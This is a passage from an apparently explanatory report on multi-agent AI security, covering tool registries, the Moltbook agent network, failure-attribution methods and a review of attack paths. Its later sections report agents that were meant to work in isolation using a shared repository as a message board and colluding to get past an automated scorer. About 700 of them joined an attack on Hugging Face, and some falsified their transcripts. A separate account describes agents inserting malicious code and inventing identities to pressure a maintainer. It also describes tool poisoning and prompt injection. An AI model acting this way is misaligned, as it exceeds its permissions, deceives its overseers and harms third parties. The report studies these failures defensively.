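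Software development accounts for 67% of the tools, and servers devoted mainly to software and other computing work received 90% of downloads. Business and finance account for 18% of the tools, but their servers received only 5% of downloads.

Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, so their high share of downloads reflects what people chose to install. Most of the rise came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These are especially important in a threat model because an agent may use the same tool to read a malicious instruction on one web page and carry it out on the next.

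As part of a trial with British financial authorities, Stein also tracked public servers that let agents make payments. Their number rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This count is a useful early warning, but it doesn't show how much money agents moved.

### What a download means

A download shows that a server was installed, but not whether an agent then used it. Tests that start a thousand fresh virtual machines a day could generate a thousand downloads, while a bank that installs the same server once and calls it a million times would generate one. Download counts also exclude copies that companies keep internally, ready-made connections in products such as Claude's website, and servers that agents reach over the internet. Stein found download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out.

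Downloads are counted per server, so Stein's 65% figure also assumes that each download represents one use of every tool on that server. If a server has nine tools that edit files and one that reads them, each download adds nine uses to the action total, even if the agent only ever reads. The rise is therefore good evidence that developers are giving agents more power to act, but weaker evidence of how often agents use that power.

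Smithery's own count of uses includes servers that users don't need to download. Computing tools made up about 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads. Software therefore seems to dominate, though download counts seem to overstate its share slightly. This comparison doesn't test the share of action tools.

### Who hosts the servers

The servers that agents reach over the internet could fail together if they share a host. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 of them. These were all 29 in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, with 50 each from the most popular, middling and obscure entries. Only 76 were reachable, and 65 of those had addresses on the network of Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites. An outage at Cloudflare could cut agents off from these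 65 servers, even if some of them run on computers elsewhere.

Economists often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI), the sum of the squares of each provider's share. The index is 1 if one provider has everything, and 0.1 if ten providers have equal shares. Six providers had 65, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1 of the reachable servers, so

HHI = (65² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) / 76² = 4,254 / 5,776 ≈ 0.736

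Sohail treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated. Cloudflare accounts for almost all of the 0.736, contributing 4,225 of the 4,254 in the numerator.

The result depends heavily on how many servers Sohail took from each registry. Of the 76 reachable servers, 56 were on Smithery's own hosting platform. Suppose that all 56 use Cloudflare, which fits the counts although Sohail doesn't confirm it. Without them, the providers have 9, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1 of the remaining 20 servers, and

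HHI = (9² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) / 20² = 110 / 400 = 0.275

This figure of about 0.28 is recalculated from Sohail's counts and does not appear in the paper. On the same assumption, weighting the two registries equally would give an index of 0.54. The lowest of the three figures is only just above 0.25. If one of Cloudflare's nine servers had instead been with a provider that had three, that figure would have been exactly 0.25.

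Sohail also gave every server equal weight, whether thousands of agents used it or none, and dates the measurements to June 2025. The index is therefore a poor guide to how many agents an outage would affect today. For the refund service, it would be more useful to know whether the order lookup and the payment system share a provider. If they do, one outage could stop both, even if servers elsewhere are spread across many providers.

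### Logins that keep inspectors out

Of the 76 reachable servers, 63 required a login before listing their tools. These included 53 of the 56 servers on Smithery's platform but only 10 of the 20 elsewhere. Smithery handles logins centrally, so developers there get this protection without building it themselves. Developers who care about security may also be more likely to choose Smithery, so Sohail doesn't claim that the platform causes the whole difference.

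A login keeps strangers from using a server's tools, but it also keeps outside inspectors from reading the tools' descriptions. An agent reads these descriptions when deciding which tool to use, so a malicious operator can hide instructions for the agent in them, an attack called *tool poisoning*. The login doesn't protect the agent from this because the agent's owner has signed in and the malicious text comes from the server itself.

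Sohail could scan only seven servers for poisoned descriptions, and all seven passed. Even if these were a random sample of open servers, up to about 35% of open servers could still have poisoned descriptions, at the 95% confidence level. The scan provides no evidence about servers behind logins.

Sohail calls this a trade-off between security and observability. It mainly affects people who want to survey many servers, because a company that plans to use one server can get a login and inspect its tools. To help surveyors, Sohail suggests that servers publish signed copies of their tool descriptions in a permanent public log. Anyone could then inspect the descriptions, and an agent's owner could check that the server hadn't substituted different ones. The log would not reveal whether a tool behaves as described.

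### Turning comments into a graph

Data on MCP servers show what agents can use, but not which agents communicate. Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, offers some evidence on this. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, while people are supposed only to watch. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta later acquired Moltbook.

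Researchers treat each Moltbook account as a node and draw an edge from each commenter to the account it replies to. If agent A writes a post, B comments on it and C replies to B, the graph has an edge from B to A and another from C to B. Some also give an edge more weight if the same agent comments repeatedly.

These arrows can mislead an analyst looking for failure paths. B's comment suggests that A's post reached B, so a fault could have travelled from A to B, against the arrow. B's comment is less certain to have reached A, because A may not have come back to read it. An agent that reads a malicious post and acts on it without commenting leaves no edge.

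A common summary of such a graph is its *reciprocity*, the share of edges matched by an edge in the opposite direction. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) calculates it for the site's first three and a half days. The data in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) run to 4 February, and those in *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) run to 8 February. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) uses 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days.

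| Study | End of data | Agents | Directed edges | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 5,981 | 70,145 | 19.7% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 4 February | 22,021 | 209,504 | 12.9% |
| Price and colleagues | 8 February | 14,067 | About 109,000 | About 1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | About 120,000 | 1,151,825 | 3.3% |

The 1% figure is so low largely because Price and colleagues counted only comments made directly on posts. If B comments on A's post and A replies, Holtz's graph has edges in both directions, but Price and colleagues' graph has only the edge from B to A unless A also comments on one of B's posts. Price and colleagues also collected at most 100 comments per post, so they lost edges from the busiest discussions.

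Part of the decline from 19.7% to 3.3% may be real, because many agents didn't stay long enough to have a conversation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 93% of agents that had posted or commented at least five times had stopped by the end of the 40 days studied. They also found that 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, and that in 86% of discussions no comment received a reply.

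### Agents compared with people

Zerhoudi and colleagues contrast their 3.3% with rates of 22% to 60% on human platforms. The 22% is the share of mutual follows on Twitter, and following an account is quite different from replying to it. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, between Moltbook up to 31 July 2026 and a similar period on Reddit in 2008, when Reddit had just begun to let users create their own communities.

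Moltbook had 5.5 comments per post and Reddit had 2.9, but only 25% of Moltbook's active accounts ever commented, compared with 41% of Reddit's. Di Ciocco and colleagues also counted how often each pattern of links among three accounts occurred. One account commenting on two others, with no other links among the three, was more common on Moltbook. Most other patterns were more common on Reddit, including mutual exchanges and chains in which A answers B and B answers C. If comments are a fair guide to who reads whom, a false claim on Moltbook would be more likely to spread from one popular post to many readers than from agent to agent along a chain.

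Attention was also highly concentrated. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) analysed 17,417 agents and 161,320 links from the first few days, and found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming links. The total number of links was about as expected for a human network of that size, so the concentration doesn't simply reflect an unusual amount of activity.

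Some hubs were accounts that attracted comments from many agents, and others were accounts that commented on many agents' posts. Price and colleagues ranked the top 20 accounts of each kind and found no overlap. One account had commented on posts by 3,473 others. An attacker who took over a popular author would reach the agents that came to read its posts, while one who took over a prolific commenter could put text under thousands of other agents' posts without waiting for any agent to visit.

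The studies disagree about whether hubs last. Price and colleagues found that the earliest quarter of accounts to post received, on average, 884 times as many upvotes as the latest quarter, although the early accounts had more time to collect them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found no lasting influencers. Both findings can be right, because an account may collect a large total in its first week and then lose its audience.

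The vote counts are doubtful. One post had 886,840 upvotes in Price and colleagues' data, but no post had more than 7,858 in Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger, later collection. Moltbook may have removed votes between the two collections, so any measure of inequality that uses votes depends on when the researchers collected them. Comments are probably a better basis for finding hubs.

### When a smaller sample changes the picture

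Ting and colleagues describe a network in which agents seldom form close groups, whereas Li, Ma and colleagues describe one made up of dense neighbourhoods. Both used the *average clustering coefficient*, which measures how often two agents linked to the same third agent are also linked to each other. It was 0.109 in Ting and colleagues' network and 0.542 in Li, Ma and colleagues' network.

Much of the difference could come from the samples. Ting and colleagues wanted 10,000 posts, but limits on access to the site left them with 3,050, while Li, Ma and colleagues started from 122,438. This measure is especially sensitive to missing edges because a triangle needs all three of its edges. If a researcher records a random fifth of a network's edges, a pair of edges that meet at the same agent survives with probability 1/25 and a triangle with probability 1/125, so the overall proportion of such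 pairs that form triangles falls to about a fifth of its true value. Ting and colleagues' sample was not a random fifth of Li, Ma and colleagues' sample, and it came later, so missing edges may not explain the whole gap.

Measured clustering also depends on the formula. Holtz found an average clustering coefficient of 0.470, but only 0.043 for the network as a whole. The average gives every agent equal weight, so many small accounts with a few connected neighbours can raise it. The whole-network figure gives more weight to hubs, whose thousands of contacts mostly don't talk to each other. It is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know whether agents can cross-check a hub's claims.

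### How far people steered the agents

Moltbook's accounts were not all independent agents. People write the files that set an agent's personality, opinions and posting rules, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains, and some bypassed the site's checks to run spam and prompt-injection campaigns. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report of a security flaw which implied that the site had little or no way to check whether a person or an agent ran an account. Hou and Ji therefore call Moltbook a hybrid of people and AI.

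*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to use timing to distinguish posts that agents make autonomously from those prompted by people. Many agents run on a schedule, so they post at regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any time. The paper measures regularity by the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of exactly four hours give 0, while gaps of one, one and ten hours, which also average four, give about 1.06. The paper treats values below 0.5 as a sign of automatic scheduling.

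Irregular posting is poor evidence that a person is behind an account, though regular posting around the clock is good evidence of automation. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may run early because somebody mentioned it, or miss a scheduled run because its owner's laptop was off. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent accounts, yet many of these acted far too fast for a person, including one with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. Their figures include comments, which *The Moltbook Illusion* leaves out because agents may write them in reaction to others, so the finding doesn't directly refute its method. Even perfectly regular posting wouldn't show that an agent chose what to write, because the posts could come from a scheduled script that a person wrote.

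Moltbook itself also steered the agents. In the usual setup, an agent downloads an instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and follows it step by step. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of these files to compare behaviour before and after six changes. On 8 February, the site limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. By contrast, agents largely ignored a suggestion to upvote good posts until the site made upvoting a step in the checklist.

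Other changes are harder to interpret because so much happened at once. After the site banned cryptocurrency promotion in its main community on 14 February, such posts fell there by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. Most of that drop came from a general decline in posting, since their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

The instruction file is also a hub, but none of the comment graphs includes it. Anyone who could change it might reach every agent that follows it within half an hour, without writing a post. An analyst using only the comment graph would start with the popular accounts and miss this route.

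### Whether a reply shows influence

A reply may show only that an agent followed its instructions. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook and told them to reply in every session to any comments on their posts. One line in an instruction file can therefore create edges in both directions between agents that have no effect on each other's later behaviour.

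Li, Li and Zhou looked for such effects by tracking the meaning of agents' posts over time. The average content of the site soon stabilized, but individual agents kept writing about different things. They barely adapted to the agents they interacted with or to the votes they received, which the researchers call "interaction without influence". Zerhoudi and colleagues found something similar with a program that classifies arguments. In 65% of cases, a comment did not support, dispute or rephrase the message it answered. The program's training data came from human debates and social media, so it may misjudge some exchanges between agents.

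Copied text is also ambiguous evidence that agents copy one another. Holtz found that 34% of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates made up 16% of all messages. Agents might have picked up these templates from one another, but a few spam accounts repeating themselves would produce the same figures. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what each agent had read before it posted.

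Even if earlier posts had no influence on later ones, the network could be unsafe. A planted instruction needs to work only once, and the harm may happen outside the posts. For example, an agent could send money to a stranger, and its next post could still look normal.

### Beyond the public record

Measurement can correct a hand-made catalogue as well as extend it. A catalogue based on the two registries would include all 179 of Sohail's servers, even though 103 were unreachable. It would probably omit that 65 of the others shared a network provider, because developers seldom list the company that relays their traffic. Repeated measurements can also reveal trends that a single list would not show, such as the move towards action tools.

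But all of this evidence comes from places that outsiders can reach. Neither Stein nor Sohail could count the tools that companies build for their own staff. The public medical tools in Stein's data could process images but not authorise prescriptions, and Stein warns that more consequential tools may exist in private. Counting could become harder still if agents write tools as they need them, because a tool that an agent writes for one task and then deletes leaves nothing in a public repository. The share of new MCP servers with signs of AI help had already risen from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

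Links between companies are just as hard to see, because an exchange between two companies' agents through A2A creates no download, registry entry or public post. Each company may keep a log of its own side, but perhaps nobody compares the two until something goes wrong.

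## Failure paths reconstructed from logs and incidents

After a group of agents fails, its logs may show the path the fault took. But a log lists events in chronological order, and the cause may have occurred many steps before anyone noticed a problem. Researchers therefore turn the log into a graph and search it backwards from the failure.

In *AgentTrace* (2026), each node is a single action, such as a message, a tool call or a decision. An agent that acts ten times appears as ten nodes, whereas an interaction graph would show it once. Edges connect an agent's action to its next one, the sending of a message to its receipt, and an action that produces data to one that uses it.

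For the refund on the headphones, the search would go like this:

1. It starts at the harm, the transaction agent's payment, and follows an edge back to the supervisor's approval.
2. The approval rests on two earlier actions, the database agent's report and the policy agent's ruling.
3. The ruling leads back, through the supervisor's question, to the same database report.
4. The report leads back to the lookup in the order table, where the log ends.

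The graph shows the supervisor's mistake, because the supervisor's two pieces of evidence come from one source. The clerk's typing error appears there only if the order table keeps its own history.

Investigators still have to decide which step to blame. Researchers usually follow *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the Who&When benchmark, and look for the *decisive error*, the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This works well when only one agent makes a mistake. It works less well for the headphones, because a correct date from the database agent would have prevented the refund, but that agent could not have known the recorded date was wrong. It works worst for the compensation cap. Reducing either $60 credit to $40 would have kept the total within $100, so the decisive error would be the first agent's credit,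 which broke no limit when it was granted.

### Comparing the plan with the run

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an early design, does some of this while the agents are still working. It draws one graph of every interaction that a system's design allows and another of the interactions that actually happen. A monitoring agent compares the two and looks for known attack paths.

The researchers tested the monitor on an email assistant with three agents, which sort messages, summarise them and write replies. In both staged attacks, the malicious email took a route that legitimate emails also take, so the path alone couldn't reveal the attack. The monitor also had to assess what the messages said and who received the replies. The researchers report that it caught both attacks and another on Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft. These demonstrations don't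 show how often the monitor would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the monitor or the infrastructure on which the agents run.

Investigators often have only the log, without a diagram of the system's design. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the topology from the messages. A language model proposes links between agents and cites a passage as evidence for each, and a program checks the citations. The method then assigns the system to one of four shapes: layers, a central hub, equal peers, or a shared message pool that all agents can read.

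It chose the right shape for 94% of 851 logs, but those logs came from three frameworks that each had only one shape, so recognising the framework would have been enough. Accuracy fell to 76% on 408 logs from a single framework set up in all four shapes. The shared pool was the hardest to recognise, at 57%, probably because agents that communicate through a common store don't address each other directly.

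Knowing the shape helped a small model classify failures into 14 types, such as withheld information. Its score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, rose from 0.17 to 0.35 out of 1. A larger model's score rose only from 0.37 to 0.40. Designers can act on these classifications more easily than investigators can, because the classifications don't identify the agent or step at fault.

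### Naming the agent and the step

Who&When is a test set of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. An algorithm assembled the teams of agents for 126 of the runs, and people designed the team for the other 58. Some of those 58 runs last more than 100 steps.

The best recent methods search in different ways. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has one agent draw a graph of who influenced whom. A second agent follows the graph backwards and moves the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm from the raw log that the error came from there. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent used its sources correctly. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces errors back from the final failure and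 looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on the internal activity of a language model as it reads the log, without building a graph.

| Method | Right agent, algorithm's teams | Right step, algorithm's teams | Right agent, people's team | Right step, people's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues | 71% | 55% | 64% | 29% |
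| Guo and colleagues | 67% | 54% | 59% | 31% |
| *Error-Propagation Modeling* | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| Jin and colleagues | Not reported | 45% | Not reported | 33% |

The differences in the last column amount to about two runs out of 58, so they are weak evidence of which method is best. *DeFA* (2026) reports only a combined result for all 184 runs, in which it found the right agent 72% of the time and the right step 53% of the time. Combining the other methods' results the same way gives 42–47% for the step. *DeFA* is therefore probably the most accurate, although the methods used different language models.

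In an example from *DeFA*, a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table was right, but the second agent had overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*. All three steps lie on the failure path, and only checking the second agent's result against the table shows that the error began at step 16.

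This may be why edges alone help so little in some tests. When Guo and colleagues gave a model the dependencies between steps, its accuracy changed by −0.3 to +3.5 percentage points across four sets of runs. Adding the checks on how agents used their sources raised accuracy by another 2.4 to 3.4 points on each set. *DeFA* benefits more from its graphs, since removing both cut its accuracy on steps from 53% to 36%. Bakish and colleagues' full procedure found the right step in 69 of 125 runs, compared with 58 when the same model just read the raw log.

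Long runs remain difficult. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, *DeFA* found the right step only 17% of the time.

Scores are much higher on errors that researchers planted. Jin and colleagues found 91% of the planted errors in Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, after training on other runs from it. Guo and colleagues found 57–81% of planted errors but only 31–54% of natural ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot, and some logs show which step was planted. In 636 of 811 runs from one system, the planted step was the only one that didn't match the orchestrator's record of its instructions. Guo and colleagues deleted those records before their tests.

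Handovers between agents seem to be a large part of what makes failures hard to trace. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests on Who&When Pro because existing methods already solved nearly all of them.

A developer can still use a method that is wrong half the time, because checking a suggested step takes much less work than reading a whole log. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs they examined.

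### A message board among isolated agents

These methods all start from the log of a known group of agents. In July 2026, investigators first had to identify which agents belonged to the group, because OpenAI had not intended the agents to form one.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit flaws in software, and intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they did not all do so. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the investigation.

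All the agents installed software from Artifactory, an internal repository that didn't hide one user's activity from another. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the required way, so many of the agents had impossible tasks. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks used the repository to ask others for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

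The agents looked for a way to pass tasks they couldn't solve. They soon worked out the expected answers, but predicted that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Some sought data held by Hugging Face that might show how the scorer worked, and about 700 agents joined an attack on the company. They obtained private database records and code. OpenAI's version of the test didn't actually check the transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

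Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports a similar motive from OpenAI's account, in which agents on the board spent far more time on the extremely difficult tasks.

The intended interaction graph has no edges between agents. If we add the repository as a node, it has an edge to each agent because it supplies them with software, but there is still no path from one agent to another.

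The actual graph also has an edge from each participating agent to the repository, because what one agent left there could reach the rest. This makes the repository the hub of a two-way star. With 1,200 agents, 2,400 edges connect about 1.4 million ordered pairs of agents, each in two steps.

A graph of who gave orders to whom has a different hub, an agent that sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. It had a large budget left for its own task. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work traceable to this agent, often through other agents. Stopping this agent would have left the board in place, and others took over much of the coordination during the attack.

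The messages clearly changed what their readers did, unlike most replies on Moltbook. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning shows that they knew joining in was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". Agents behaved similarly when Wu and colleagues gave them unsafe work to continue.

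Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. An analyst who assumed each agent would pursue only its own score would not have expected this.

### Which step would have found the missing edge

Reviewing the intended messages would not have found it, because the agents were not meant to message each other. An ecosystem graph would have shown that every agent depended on the repository, but an analyst would probably have seen this as an outage risk.

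STRIDE comes closer, because its questions about a data store include tampering and disclosure. A careful team might have answered that agents could leave traces in the repository and that other agents could see them. Each problem might look minor on its own, but together they mean that agents could use the repository to send each other messages.

The most useful step before the checklist would have been to draw a graph with every shared component as a node and separate edges for reading and writing, then search for a path between any two agents that should be isolated. Testers can then check the real system by having one agent leave a harmless marker and seeing whether another can find it. The threat model would also need to include the agents under test as possible attackers, because a team that considered only outsiders might never check what the agents could write.

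This is easier to recommend in hindsight, because agents in a large company share many services and the search would flag many channels that no agent will ever use.

By July, though, OpenAI had already seen this happen. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that agents communicated through Artifactory in May. According to CyberScoop, this began on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and an internal team noticed the activity. In early July, heavy use by agents caused an outage. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July, which erased the messages, and allowed tests to resume on 7 July. Agents were communicating through the repository again by 8 July, because they still shared it.

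Part of the failure was therefore not updating the threat model when new evidence arrived. OpenAI conceded in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Evidence of the path was also split between two companies' logs. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison notes that Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous agents on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in OpenAI's own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

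### How far to trust the reconstruction

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents reading the transcripts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

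At least 96 transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified. The investigators found small, obvious tests, but they might have missed more skilful falsifications. SentinelAgent's design assumes that agents do not falsify records. If an agent can alter the log, any method that searches it backwards may identify the wrong step.

The central findings are more reliable than the details. To check their coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. The findings about motives are less certain than the number of messages or the existence of the board because they depend partly on an AI agent's interpretation.

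The terms of the investigation are open to criticism. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, which are the questions where an outside opinion would be most valuable. OpenAI also asked to add a question about whether the benchmark had contributed.

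METR disclosed these terms and took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also admitted that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. OpenAI did give the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and it invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps.

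Even a perfect account of this incident would show only that isolated agents can find each other, not how often they do. Dividing 1,200 by the number of agents launched doesn't give a useful rate, because the agents didn't join independently. Once the first few had set up the board, the others could all find it, so for estimating a rate, the incident is closer to one event than to 1,200.

### Other routes out of a test

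In another incident that month, agents in a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Those 10 runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate comes from two challenges in which AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so it doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

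The path was also different. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes how agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The path ran from an agent to a public project, through the maintainer's decision, and potentially on to every program that used the project. A map of agents alone would leave out the maintainer, whose approval the agents needed. The ecosystem graph would show who else was at risk. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, reports that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no resulting harm.

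Scientific American reports that human error during testing gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that people had lumped these incidents together although they involved different failures. The distinction matters for prevention because giving each agent its own repository would have removed the hub at OpenAI but would not have helped at AISI, where the agents had internet access by design.

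## What a review of 197 studies shows

People are less likely to confuse different failures if they record each one in the same format. Yang and colleagues, who distinguished the four positions from which an attacker can start, proposed a notation for this in their September 2026 review of 197 works on multi-agent security. They class 115 of the works as established and 82 as emerging. Nearly all the established works they list as evidence for attack paths have appeared in a journal or at a conference or workshop, while the emerging ones are preprints or files in public archives.

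### Writing down a failure path

The notation has three parts. The first is the attacker's position, which may be outside the system, among its users, among its agents or in its infrastructure. The second is the series of *interfaces* that the attacker's influence crosses. There are six:

- **Input:** content enters the system.
- **Message:** one agent passes something to another.
- **Shared state:** a memory, plan or file keeps something for later use.
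- **Delegated action:** an agent uses a tool or a power on another agent's behalf.
- **Collective decision:** a vote or similar rule combines several agents' answers.
- **Oversight:** a monitor watches the agents and can intervene.

The third part is the resulting failure, of which there are seven kinds:

| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Containment | Harmful influence spreads beyond the agent or context that it entered |
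| Independence | Agents that should give separate evidence depend on each other or on a common source |
| Collective decision | An attacker changes a vote or another group decision |
| Goals | The system departs from a protected objective without permission |
| Confidentiality | Protected information reaches somebody who shouldn't have it |
| Authorisation | Instructions or powers passed between agents take effect beyond their original purpose |
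| Availability | One attack blocks or uses up something that other agents need |

Yang and colleagues' running example is an attack in which text from outside reaches a powerful tool through honest agents. Its core looks like this:

external adversary → input → message → delegated action → authorisation failure

An agent doing its job reads outside content that contains an attacker's text. Other agents trust that agent and pass the content on as part of the task. It reaches an agent that can run code or send email, which acts on the request because it came from another agent. If the system also saves a plan containing the attacker's text and works from it later, the attack passes through shared state too.

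As with the wrong refund, every agent can justify its own step, so an investigator has to trace where the instruction came from and who was entitled to give it.

The notation suits some failures better than others. If the agents count as their own adversaries, the message board failure at OpenAI starts with member agents, crosses shared state and ends in a containment failure. AISI's incident doesn't fit, because an agent influenced a human maintainer. The case of the clerk who typed the wrong month has no starting position, because all four positions in the notation are for adversaries. An analyst could leave the starting position blank, as Yang and colleagues do for two privacy evaluations that have no attacker.

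### Eight recurring paths

Yang and colleagues found eight paths that recur across the literature. The last two columns count the works that they list as evidence for each:

| Path | What happens | Established | Emerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined inputs | Inputs that look acceptable separately do harm together | 10 | 5 |
| Propagation | Harmful influence spreads between agents or persists in memory | 11 | 8 |
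| Routing and roles | An attacker alters messages in transit, their route or the agents' jobs | 7 | 7 |
| Collective manipulation | Agents collude, or a few of them sway the group | 13 | 10 |
| Steering | Other agents or stored information redirect the system from a protected goal | 4, mostly indirect | 3 |
| Leakage | Private information crosses between agents | 11 | 4 |
| Delegation | An instruction gains powers that its source never had | 10 | 9 |
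| Shared resources | An attack on something shared stops other agents from working | 1 | 2 |

These counts are rough because the lists include only representative works, and the same work can support several paths. For example, one preprint about steering an agent team's plans appears in four of the eight rows.

There is more evidence on collective manipulation and propagation than on any other threat, and the least on attacks against shared resources, where the only established work describes a blocking behaviour that spreads from agent to agent. Limited research doesn't mean that such attacks are difficult, so a company whose agents all depend on one paid service should not assume it is safe from them.

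The evidence for steering looks limited partly because Yang and colleagues set a high standard for it. A study has to name a protected goal and show that interaction pushed the system away from it without permission. Lower accuracy or a change in an agent's reasoning isn't enough.

They seem to have used a looser standard when they coded 44 evaluations in detail, marking 40 as covering the steering path and 20 as covering shared resources. An evaluation can evidently touch on a path without showing that the attack works, so the lists of direct evidence are a better guide to what researchers know. Read alone, the table of coded evaluations would make steering look like one of the best-tested dangers.

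### Removing the connection

An attack that succeeds against five agents might have succeeded against one. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest removing the relation between the agents and checking whether the failure persists, shrinks or vanishes. They distinguish four kinds of effect:

| Effect | Without the interaction | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure is just as common | Give one agent the same task |
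| Amplified | The failure is rarer or milder | Give one agent the same task |
| Composition-induced | The failure disappears | Supply the parts separately, then together |
| Structurally multi-agent | The property that failed no longer exists | Keep the group and change the relation |

Hagag and colleagues' experiments with harmful requests include a likely example of an inherited effect. A single GPT-4o agent completed two of 44 harmful tasks (4.5%) that involved operating a desktop computer. An orchestrator with two specialists also completed two, but with so few completions, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. An orchestrator with four specialists completed four.

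The browser tasks show an amplified effect. A single agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks, while an orchestrator with two specialists completed 38%. The team was also slightly better at harmless tasks, so ordinary tests of ability would have favoured the more dangerous design.

One possible reason is that no agent both sees the harmful purpose and has the power to stop the work. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, gave the same harmful request to two teams of agents built with different software. In the first, the orchestrator recognised the malicious aim, but the agent that did the work received only one small step and carried it out. In the second, an agent saw the full request and refused. A single-agent system would have had no other agent to try, but here the orchestrator passed the job to another agent,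 which complied.

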